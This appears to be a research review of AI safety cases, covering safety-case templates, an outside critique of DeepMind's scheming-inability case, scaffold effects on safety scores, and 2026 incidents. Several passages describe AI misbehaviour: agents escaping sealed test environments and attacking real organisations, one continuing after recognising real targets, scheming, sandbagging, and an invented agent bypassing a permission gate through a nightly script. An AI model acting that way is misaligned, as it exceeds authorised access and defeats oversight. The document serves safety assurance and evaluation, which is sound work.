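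In this example, the red team measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The hypothetical developer enters the result into a quantitative model of how much this effort would discourage people from misusing the assistant. The developer continues to estimate the risk after release so that it can respond to new ways around the safeguards.

An example with invented numbers shows how these parts fit together. Suppose 1,000 people a year want the assistant's help with a biological attack, and each one who gets it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If the safeguards take two hours to get past, perhaps 400 people persist, and the yearly risk of a disaster is 4%. If they take 100 hours, perhaps 20 persist, and the risk is 0.2%. Now suppose somebody publishes a method that cuts the time from 100 hours to two. If the developer blocks it within a week, the extra risk is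 about 0.08%. If blocking it takes three months, the extra risk is about 1%, five times the 0.2% yearly risk. The safety case therefore depends on how fast the developer reacts as well as on how well the safeguards work.

This evidence is much closer to the deployed system than proxy-task results are, provided that the red team attacks the safeguards exactly as the company will release them. Testing the filter alone cannot show whether a banned user can open another account. Clymer and colleagues also warned in the 2024 framework that testers may put less effort into finding jailbreaks than all the users together do after release. The number of would-be attackers and their persistence are also hard to measure, and they affect the result of the invented calculation as much as the red team's 100 hours do.

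The template covers only misuse. It would not cover an assistant that gives an honest user dangerous advice, or a monitoring program that stops working during a software update, unless the failure makes misuse easier.

### Starting from the use of the system

York's BIG argument comes from the research group that wrote AMLAS and SACE. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the whole AI system, whether that system contains a narrow learned component or a general-purpose model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case considers safety alongside matters such as privacy and fairness, links the technical argument to the social and ethical ones, and follows established safety practice, including attention to the context of use.

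Hazards can come from the context in which a model is used as well as from new behaviour by the model, and the safety case needs evidence about both the whole system and its components. For example, if a hospital uses a language model to advise nurses on doses, an inability argument would do little to show that this use is safe, because the danger is that a nurse believes an ordinary mistake. A case about the whole system would need to cover what the nurse sees, how much time she has and whether a pharmacist checks the dose. One suitable test would be to plant wrong doses in the model's answers during a simulated shift and count how many reach the patient.

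The model's developer cannot run this test alone, because the nurses and the pharmacist work for the hospital. The developer can supply only the part of the argument about the model, and the hospital must supply the rest. This follows the division of work that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

### Assembling a case from standard parts

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, provides a set of reusable parts that developers can combine into many different safety cases. It is based on a review of 112 studies, some of which cover older kinds of system. The review found that many safety cases claim a system is no worse than some baseline without explaining how safe the baseline is. Many also omit whether their evidence is independent, recent or reproducible, and no more than about a tenth of the studies link claims to monitoring after release.

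The kit sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types. A claim may be that a system is safe outright, that it is at least as safe as another, that it is safe within certain limits, or that it lacks a dangerous capability. Four patterns combine these types to address common problems: discovering hazards during testing, having no correct answer to test against, updating a system repeatedly, and meeting several numerical thresholds at once.

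In the pattern for discovering hazards, developers may find during testing, for example, that the system reveals its hidden instructions. They work out the cause, add a filter and test again to show that the rate of these leaks has fallen below a limit. This links the hazard to a test of the measure that addresses it, much as in ISO 26262. However, the list of hazards contains only those that testing has already found.

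The review also includes a pilot of the pattern for problems without a correct answer. A government normally has two people score each bid for a public contract. In the pilot, GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, replaced one of them. The top claim was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, the rate of inconsistent assessments was 3.0% for two people and 2.8% for one person with the AI. The researchers report that the result stayed below the 5% limit with 95% confidence.

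This evidence comes from the assembled process, including the human reviewer, which is unusual among the templates. But it only weakly supports the top claim. With 200 bids, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than one bid. If each bid counted once, as either consistent or inconsistent, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around 2.8% would be about 6%, above the limit. The interval could be narrower if each bid produced several scores. A person and a model can also agree on an unfair score, so consistency does not show that the scores are correct.

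The researchers considered broad categories of risk, such as security, privacy and fairness, but did not start from specific hazards. One such hazard is that a supplier might hide an instruction in its bid telling the model to award full marks. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* itself mentions this kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, as something developers may discover only in realistic tests. The consistency figures would reveal the problem only if some of the synthetic bids contained such instructions.

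The framework's limits are clearest in its treatment of verification. It accepts test results, certificates and proofs as evidence, but "does not model the verification processes that produce them". The paper presents this as a division of labour with other research, and lists qualities that evidence should have, such as independence, coverage and recency. But a developer could still complete the whole template with a report on the model alone. A reviewer would have to find out separately which components were present during the test and which hazard the testers had in mind.

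### What the templates left behind

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance at York, examined the frontier templates in March 2026. They say the templates borrowed the definition of a safety case, the notations and the claim that safety cases have worked in other industries. They argue that this record is no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI unless AI companies also adopt the engineering that precedes the safety argument.

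Their main objection is to the focus on deployment. The 2024 framework mentions only briefly that developers could adapt it to training decisions. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. They also test it, for example against bird strikes, but nobody would accept the absence of a crash during testing as the whole argument for its safety.

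They also object to how the templates choose hazards. *Goal misspecification*, giving an AI system a goal that differs from what people want, is a recognised hazard. But if catastrophe is defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, it is unclear whether goal misspecification still counts when it causes less damage. The threshold excludes many smaller harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

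The templates also lack the safety requirements that carmakers set between identifying hazards and testing. Feakins and colleagues call setting such requirements one of the greatest challenges for advanced AI, because the field has few established standards to guide it. In an inability case, the developer goes directly from a threat to a test of the model's capabilities. The developer doesn't specify what the monitor, the shutdown procedure or the human reviewer must achieve, so there is nothing to test them against.

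Some of the criticism is about particular proposals. Feakins and colleagues point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. AI regulators might still benefit from hearing an opposing argument. Feakins and colleagues also object to the 2024 framework's suggestion that regulators turn safety arguments into fixed rules, since safety cases were introduced to allow more flexibility than such rules.

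The earlier work contains partial answers. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor a system after release and withdraw its certificate if new evidence invalidates the case. They would derive fixed rules from a safety argument. For example, if a model can survive and copy itself on the internet, its developer must secure the weights. A rule with a stated reason is easier to change when the reason no longer applies.

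*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* gives a stronger reason for concentrating on tests after training. Aircraft engineers specify what a part will do before they build it, but AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so they cannot complete the list of hazards beforehand.

Feakins and colleagues accept that AI is different but argue that early decisions still affect the risk. Their example is a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which it learns from its training data. Developers cannot remove all of this material from the data, so they train the model on people's ratings of its answers to make it refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, they add *deliberative alignment*, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings can also make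 a model flatter its users, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that residual risk.

A record of these decisions would help a reviewer understand why the model might be safe, and it would list hazards that a team testing the finished product might not think of. But only tests can show whether the training worked. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a case that begins with testing should be called a safety case than about the value of testing.

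Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because safety cases make people reason worse about risk. Feakins and colleagues see this as a version of an old complaint in their field about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision already made. Their remedy is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. This would help only if the company were willing to change its decision when the evidence was unfavorable.

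Their own example shows how difficult the alternative is. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. For each, it includes measures during development, at deployment and afterwards, so it spans far more of the system's life than an inability case does. The supporting evidence, however, is published research on separate methods, such as filtering training data and blocking jailbreaks. That is enough for an illustration, but it cannot show that the methods work together in one product. The example also lacks a test of an assembled system against these two hazards.

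### The templates compared

The table describes the evidence that each template calls for or uses in its example. A developer could add tests of the deployed system to any template, and whether omitting those tests matters depends on the claim.

| Template | Top claim | Where hazards enter | How claims are divided | Evidence at the bottom | Model or deployed system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (2024) | The macrosystem is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | List of unacceptable outcomes, then ways to cause them | By outcome, then by subsystem and interaction | Proxy tasks, security tests, estimates of collective behaviour | Mostly the model for inability; indirect estimates for the whole |
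| Goemans and colleagues (2024) | The model lacks capabilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk | Risk models of cyberattacks | By risk model, then by proxy task | Capability tests | Model |
| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) | Safeguards keep the risk of misuse low | Threat models of misuse | By the effort safeguards demand, its effect on misuse, and the response after release | Red-team results, a risk calculation, response plans | Model with its safeguards, then the released assistant |
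| BIG argument (2025) | The AI system is safe in its context, with other ethical concerns considered | Context of use and new model behaviour | By social, ethical and technical aspects, for the system and its components | Evidence about the system and its components | Both |
| *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) | Varies; in the pilot, the new process is at least as safe as the old | Varies; during testing in one pattern, broad risk categories in the pilot | By type of claim and argument | Any finished result; in the pilot, a trial with 200 synthetic bids | Either; in the pilot, the model with a human reviewer |
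| Feakins and colleagues (2026), example | The system does not lead to catastrophic impact | Named hazardous events | By event, then by stage of the system's life | Published research on separate safety methods | Neither; no single system |

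## An outside review of Google DeepMind's published safety case

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case based on tests of a real model. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, could not cause severe harm through *scheming*. A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its true abilities. They make an inability argument, so their conclusion is supposed to hold even if the model has such goals.

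In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a critique, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They looked for much the same links between hazards and tests that carmakers establish under ISO 26262.

### The argument and the tests

The case depends on two abilities. *Stealth* is the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing. *Situational awareness* is the ability to discover and use relevant details of one's own deployment. In outline, with simplified wording, the argument runs as follows:

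- **Claim 1:** Even if the model were misaligned, it could not cause severe harm in this deployment.
  - **Claim 2:** To cause severe harm there, it would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
    - **Evidence:** Threat modelling, examples and expert consensus.
  - **Claim 3:** It lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - **Claim 4:** It lacks top human-level stealth.
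      - **Evidence:** Five proxy tasks, with human scores for comparison.
    - **Claim 5:** It lacks basic situational awareness.
      - **Evidence:** Eleven proxy tasks.

Three threats underlie Claim 2: a model could sabotage code, sabotage research or manipulate decisions. The high standard for stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. A model under comparable oversight would therefore have to be as stealthy as those people.

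Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes some of the tasks. In one stealth task, the model works in customer support and must resolve as many tickets as possible. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. In a typical awareness task, a setting severely limits how much text the model can produce at a time. The model can complete its assignment only if it notices the limit and changes the setting.

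Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tasks and two of the eleven awareness tasks. It had 50 attempts at each awareness task and failed all 50 on eight of the tasks. Its best awareness result was 42%, on a task that required it to give itself access to a disabled tool. Phuong and colleagues concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds to a careful reading

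The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified the meaning of its top claim before the reviewers began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from published documents.

Their method was Assurance 2.0, the strict form of CAE that Bloomfield and Rushby favour. Its aim is *indefeasible confidence*, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. An ordinary reader notes whatever seems wrong. A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 goes through every step of the argument and checks four things:

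- **The step from lower claims to a higher one.** The author must justify it with a *side-warrant*, for example a reason to think that the lower claims cover everything.
- **The step from evidence to a claim.** The author must explain why this result supports this claim.
- **Any general theory behind the argument.** The author must show that it is sound and applies here.
- **Defeaters.** The author must have dealt with every one.

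DeepMind's case had problems at each of these points. For instance, it attaches test results directly to claims, a gap that Feakins and colleagues also found in the template for cyberattacks. Barrett and colleagues also objected to Claim 3, which requires the model to lack only one of two abilities, stealth or situational awareness. If a company puts details of the deployment into the model's instructions, the model has information it would otherwise have needed situational awareness to find. Its failure on the awareness tasks then no longer shows that it is safe, and the case depends on the model's lack of stealth. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that both abilities are absent.

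It is less clear how much the method found that a good reader would have missed. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the later findings, and the team could already tell that the case was incomplete. When the team returned to the notes at the end, they also found a few significant points that the structured review had not developed. One was that the case covers whether the model can scheme but not how likely it is to try. Another was that it treats the ability to scheme as all-or-nothing, when a model may have it in part.

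The reviewers had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before their first reading, so the comparison does not isolate the method's effect. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance also found more problems in that reading, so expertise explains some of the findings. Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, developed Assurance 2.0 with Rushby, so the team's good opinion of the method is not independent evidence. The method's clearest benefit is that it gives developers a list of defeaters, each attached to a particular claim, so they know what to answer.

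### From hazard to test

Barrett and colleagues compared the published case with the documents that accompany a safety case in established industries:

| Step | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| System definition | A description of the models and test environments, but no boundary for the deployed system |
| Hazards and risks | Three threat models in prose, with no hazard log and no argument that the list is complete |
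| Risk targets | No numerical target and no rating of how rigorous the safety work must be |
| Verification | Detailed evaluations, with no links to safety requirements or to a required level of confidence |
| Controls in operation | No description of how the controls work in the deployment |
| Residual risk | No summary of the risk that remains |

These documents may exist inside Google. The reviewers could establish only that DeepMind had not published them with the case.

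The missing system definition affects everything below it in the table. The case is about "internal deployment", which could mean use by DeepMind's researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake in a research experiment is a very different hazard from one in software on billions of phones. The reviewers considered severity, exposure and controllability, as carmakers do to set an ASIL, and concluded that the case needed very rigorous support. But they did not know what "internal" means, and their judgement of exposure depended partly on it.

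The reviewers also had to define severe harm themselves. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers settled on a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

A hypothetical example of code sabotage shows how a test can be linked to a safety requirement. The hazard is that harmful code written by the model reaches a product. The requirement might be that human reviewers and automated checks together stop at least 99% of deliberate flaws. Engineers could test this by planting 300 flaws in code awaiting review. If the reviewers and checks caught all 300, the engineers could be 95% confident that the requirement was met for flaws of that kind. DeepMind's 16 tasks measure what the model can do, so they cannot show whether Google's own code review would meet such a requirement, although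 Claim 2 depends on the assumption that Google's oversight works.

### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

Claim 2 depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In the diagram of the argument, DeepMind labels the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

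The review offers two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and, by one estimate, cost the British economy up to £2.3 billion. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both changes got through the companies' ordinary controls, so nobody needed to hide anything.

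Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind's comparison is with employees who try to sabotage a company. Still, if a company's checks can miss an honest mistake of this size, a saboteur might need only one change that looks like an honest mistake. This casts doubt on the premise, though it does not show how much stealth a model would need.

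The support for the other half of Claim 2 is also weaker than the "expert consensus" DeepMind describes. DeepMind cites two works to show that a model needs basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers agree that both explain why awareness matters for deliberate scheming, but neither establishes a minimum level of awareness. One also describes failures that require no awareness, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training. Those failures fall outside a case about scheming, but Claim 1 is worded broadly enough to include them.

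### A model of the deployed system

Since DeepMind had not published a description of the whole system, the reviewers drew up their own. It has eleven components in four layers:

| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The developer who sets the task; the reviewer who can approve or stop the work |
| Orchestration | The scaffold; the assembly of prompts and context; the memory |
| Inference | The language model |
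| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; monitors; logs; escalation and incident response |

They conclude that DeepMind's evaluations test only one of the eleven, the language model.

That is slightly too strong, and elsewhere in the review Barrett and colleagues say more carefully that the tests are "mainly" of the base model. Google ran the evaluations with a scaffold that prompts the model to reason and reflect. The awareness tasks let the model work on a computer and change its settings, and one stealth task includes a monitor that the model must evade. But nothing in the published case shows that these stand-ins resembled the scaffold, memory, permissions and monitors that Google's staff would use.

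The difference matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. In the test for the awareness task with the limited output, the model starts with no record of earlier work and has to discover the setting itself. In a deployment with memory, an earlier session may have recorded where the setting is and how to change it. The system can then pass a test that the model failed, even though the model is no more capable than before. Prompts, retrieved documents and tool results can have the same effect.

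DeepMind's approach has a reasonable basis. If a model had no trace of the two abilities, adding a memory would probably not turn it into a competent schemer, and Clymer and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they ask for a margin of safety. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did solve some of the tasks, so DeepMind needs to know how much the other components add. The reviewers suggest that DeepMind either test the whole agent as its staff will use it or limit the claim to what it tested. Limiting the claim would take almost no work, but the resulting case would no longer support a decision to deploy.

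### Weighing the test results

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Failed tests are strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a model with that capability would have passed them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model without stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time and a model with stealth would fail them 20% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be about 83% confident that the model lacks stealth after seeing it fail. If the tests resembled real work so poorly that a stealthy model would fail them 60% of the time, the same failure would raise that confidence to only about 61%.

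Barrett and colleagues declined to publish numbers of this kind, because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlap. They used five verbal categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, and gave these judgements:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on these tasks | Moderate |
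| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

No claim has strong support. The evidence is moderate for claims about what the model did in the tests and weak for claims about what it could do in a deployment.

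Two of the five stealth tasks provide most of the evidence. In one, the model must take a forbidden action and then hide that it did so. In the other, it must word prohibited content so that a monitor does not flag it. A model with excellent stealth should do well on both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. Failure on the customer-support task is harder to interpret, because a model that plans badly would also fail. The decision-manipulation task counts slightly against DeepMind's claim, because in DeepMind's own results, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

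Most of the eleven awareness tasks are alike. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file. If a model with good awareness had an even chance of failing each task independently, it would fail all nine once in 512 tries. If one obstacle, such as reluctance to edit such files, decided all nine results, the model would fail all nine half the time. The reviewers therefore count the eleven tasks as about three distinct tests. They also point out that a model may fail because it gives up early or uses tools clumsily.

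Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind has not ruled out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, perhaps because it recognises the test.

Two of the reviewers weighed the evidence. They found the exercise useful for examining it from different sides, but said that the results were "not directly useful". Other reviewers might well categorize some of the tasks differently. The broad conclusion is more secure because it depends mainly on the difference between the tests and a real deployment, which anyone can check.

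### How much the criticism counts against DeepMind

The reviewers could write such a detailed critique because DeepMind had published so much. They call the case unusually explicit about its structure, its evidence and some of its weaknesses, and they commend DeepMind for releasing the evaluations. They credit DeepMind with identifying ten of the 20 defeaters they list. These include the possibilities that AI systems act too fast for human oversight, that commercial pressure leads a company to oversee them less closely than it oversees people, and that the tests are too specific. The reviewers object that DeepMind neither resolved these problems nor estimated the risk they leave.

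The reviewers may also have applied the wrong standard. They judged the case as support for a decision to deploy, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way. The evidence is mixed. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, the summary that Google published with the model, cites the case. But in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described its earlier approach to the subject as exploratory, and two months later Google said that it had set no explicit criteria for accepting risk in this area. If the case was a research exercise, the lack of a hazard log is not a serious fault.

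However, Google later used the argument to assess a product, Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved three of the eleven situational awareness tasks and one of the four stealth tasks. Outside testers found that it had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google concluded that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Because Google used this reasoning to discount a worrying result, the weak connection between the tests and the deployment matters in practice, whatever Google called the original case.

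The reviewers also set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural bias of people who write a safety case. They wrote three counter-cases, similar in spirit to the risk cases that Clymer and colleagues proposed. In one they challenge the evaluations, and in another the reliance on human oversight. In the third they argue that no set of product tests can be enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing. They do not try to prove that severe harm will happen, or claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They say the gaps reflect the state of the whole field and are not specific to DeepMind.

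Phuong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

### Google's approach since then

On their first reading, the reviewers noted a lack of evidence about whether the model would try to scheme. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* has since provided some. It reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an automated tester tried to provoke them. Reasoning related to scheming was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. These rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios, so they do not predict how often a model would misbehave in real use. But they make it harder to base a safety case on good behaviour, which would then have to rely more on limits to the model's abilities or on outside controls.

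Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out ten days before the date on the review. It treats stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked" capability level, above which misalignment risks may begin to arise. Google promises to periodically assess the residual risk of models that reach this level, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. Those assessments would supply one of the documents the reviewers found missing. But Google still considers a model acceptable without such an assessment if it reaches none of the framework's levels, on the grounds that it should lack the necessary capabilities. The case for a model in Gemini 2.5 Pro's position would therefore still depend on inferring that deployment is safe because the model failed the capability tests.

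Google now also uses safeguards that an inability argument does not need. Google DeepMind says it is deploying Gemini 4 Argon with mitigations that monitor the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and stop the model when necessary. A safety case that relies on such a monitor needs tests of the model and the monitor together to show that the monitor notices harmful actions and stops them in time.

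## Verifying the whole deployed system before release

Some people say that AI safety practice lacks a test of the whole deployed system. In their account, a developer describes a deployment and works out what could go wrong in it, but then collects evidence about the model alone. The developer never tests whether the model, its scaffold, its permissions, its monitors and the people who oversee it together prevent the hazards on the list. This is like a carmaker analysing the hazards of motorway driving but testing only the brake's control unit on a bench before selling the car.

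Google DeepMind's published case fits this description. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it has threat models and detailed evaluations, but no safety requirements to connect them. The claim, however, overstates the gap in the field as a whole. Companies do attack their safeguards in combination and release products in stages, and in 2026 OpenAI began to review the environments in which its agents run. It is still hard to find a published set of tests of one assembled system that is based on that system's hazards.

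### Whether results for a model carry over to the system

Testing a model alone would often be enough if the model behaved the same way in every scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether six leading models do. Each model answered questions from four safety benchmarks, first directly and then through three kinds of scaffold. The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Gringras registered the plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

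Two of the scaffolds made little difference on average. One has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other uses several agents. Each lowered the safety score by 0.8 percentage points, and Gringras had decided beforehand to treat scores within two points of each other as equivalent. The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, splits a task among several workers and merges their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

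Much of that drop may come from the measurement. When the map-reduce scaffold split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers were answering a different question. Gringras found that changing the same questions from multiple choice to open-ended moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats need different scoring methods. But a scaffold that drops part of its input is dangerous in real use too. If a coding agent's scaffold splits up a job and leaves out the sentence "do not touch the customer database", the worker never receives that instruction and could change the database, even if the model reliably follows the instructions it does receive.

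The averages also hid large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. The results support this for the properties studied, but the benchmarks consist only of questions, and none lets an agent change anything. Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the test software, so Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work.

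### A coding agent with write access: an illustration

In this invented example, an online pharmacy uses a coding agent to repair its software. The agent can write to the company's systems, including the live prescription database. Engineers call live data *production data* to distinguish it from test copies. The hazard is that *the agent changes production data outside its authorised task*. For instance, an employee asks the agent to correct how the website displays dates. The agent finds that 40,000 prescriptions store their dates in an old format and converts them all, but swaps the day and month in some. As a result, some patients get their medicine weeks late.

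The safety goal is that *no production record changes unless an employee has approved a task that covers that record*. It doesn't refer to any component, and anyone can check it by comparing the database before and after a job.

Four parts of the system serve this goal. A human approver looks at each task and issues a permit, which lists the tables the agent may change, the maximum number of records and an expiry time. A permission gate, which is ordinary software, compares every write with the permit. A monitor watches the changes that reach the database. The model itself should also keep to its task. The engineers write one requirement for each part:

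- **Model:** If it cannot finish a task within the permit, it stops and asks in at least 99% of trials.
- **Permission gate:** It rejects every write outside the permit, and rejects all writes if it cannot read the permit.
- **Monitor:** It suspends the agent's access within 10 seconds of a change outside the permit.
- **Human approver:** He or she refuses at least 95% of requests that cover more records than the task needs.

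As with the brake, the opposite error also matters. The gate must accept every write that the permit covers, because a pharmacist who discovers a wrong dose needs it corrected within minutes.

The engineers then plan their tests. They run all of them except the final trial on a sealed copy of the company's systems.

| Test | What must happen | Part of a model-only evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| **Model:** set tasks that it could finish only by exceeding the permit | It stops and asks in 99% of trials | Yes |
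| **Gate:** send writes with the wrong table, an expired permit or one record too many | It rejects them all and accepts valid writes | No |
| **Monitor:** replay a day's changes with forbidden ones mixed in | It suspends access within 10 seconds | No |
| **Approver:** add oversized requests to an ordinary day's queue | He or she refuses 95% of them | No |
| **Assembly, all parts working:** run the agent on a month of old tasks | Only approved records differ afterwards | No |
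| **Assembly, model fails:** instruct the model to change other records | No other record changes | No |
| **Assembly, gate fails:** let every write through | The monitor stops the agent while staff can still repair the damage by hand | No |
| **Assembly, monitor fails:** switch it off | The gate accepts no more writes | No |
| **Assembly, approver fails:** approve every request | The gate still refuses to open whole tables | No |
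| **Trial:** let staff use the agent on real work, and hold each change for a pharmacist to check | No unapproved change, and urgent corrections still get through | No |

Some evaluations that developers call model tests also include a scaffold and a few simulated tools. These would cover part of the fifth row, but they would use stand-ins for the pharmacy's gate, database and staff.

As with the garage door, the assembled system can fail even when every part has passed its own test. Suppose the gate blocks a write, and the agent completes its task by editing a maintenance script that runs every night under the company's account. The script's writes bypass the gate, so the records change even though the gate worked as specified. Testers who compare the database before and after will find the change, because they are checking for the hazard rather than for a fault in the gate.

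Making the gate fail reveals a different problem, which is that the monitor can meet its requirement and still allow more damage than staff can repair by hand. If the agent changes 200 records per second, it can change 2,000 in the 10 seconds before the monitor suspends it. If the engineers limit the agent to 5 records per second, it can change only 50 in that time.

The approver and the gate are also less independent than they look, so multiplying their failure rates would understate the risk that a forbidden change gets through. The gate enforces whatever permit the approver has issued. If the approver misses one oversized request in 20, the gate will accept every write that the missed request covers. The gate therefore needs a fixed limit of its own that no permit can override.

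The trial could show that the safety goal itself is wrong. Busy employees might request week-long permits for every table to avoid asking again. An approved task would then cover every record, so the agent could convert all 40,000 dates without violating the goal. The engineers would have to limit how broad a permit may be. They are unlikely to discover this problem without watching people do their ordinary work.

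### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, three organisations found that AI agents they were testing for hacking ability had acted against real targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to leave a sealed test environment and then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations.

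Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that supplied the test environment. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. No test of a model could have revealed this mistake, because it was a mismatch between the instructions and the network. Finding it required checking the assembled environment, for example by trying to reach an outside address before the run. Anthropic agrees that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped.

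AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had no monitor on the evaluation itself. The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but the same access became dangerous with later ones, and AISI says it did not revisit its judgement quickly enough as models improved.

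AISI found such behaviour in about 8% of runs, and Anthropic found it in one in 23,500. Both organisations had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, among other models. The figures are not comparable, because the tasks, the mix of models and the access to the internet all differed. These differences are a reason to state the configuration with any failure rate and not to treat the rate as a property of the model.

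AISI also found that when its agents could not solve the task as intended, they kept looking for other ways. In some runs, faulty instructions had suggested that no permitted solution existed. The pharmacy's gate creates a similar obstacle whenever it refuses a write, so testers who evaluate the model without the gate will not see what the agent does after a refusal.

These tests don't show how often released products would behave in the same way, because the testers had asked the agents to break into systems and had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour, but it describes no test of the model and safeguards together. It could test this by repeating the tasks with the safeguards on, in an environment that really is sealed.

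The incidents also give reasons to keep testing the models themselves. Of Anthropic's three models, the oldest continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. But if the models do differ in this way, testing only the whole system might not reveal it, because a good safeguard could mask the difference.

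### Tests of assembled systems that companies already run

OpenAI's response to its incident resembles the supposedly missing step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused research work in which its models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strongly, restricted network access and had people attack the research environments to find weaknesses.

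OpenAI also requires its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing work it covers. The time limits apply to the whole system of models, software and people, and OpenAI could test them with drills.

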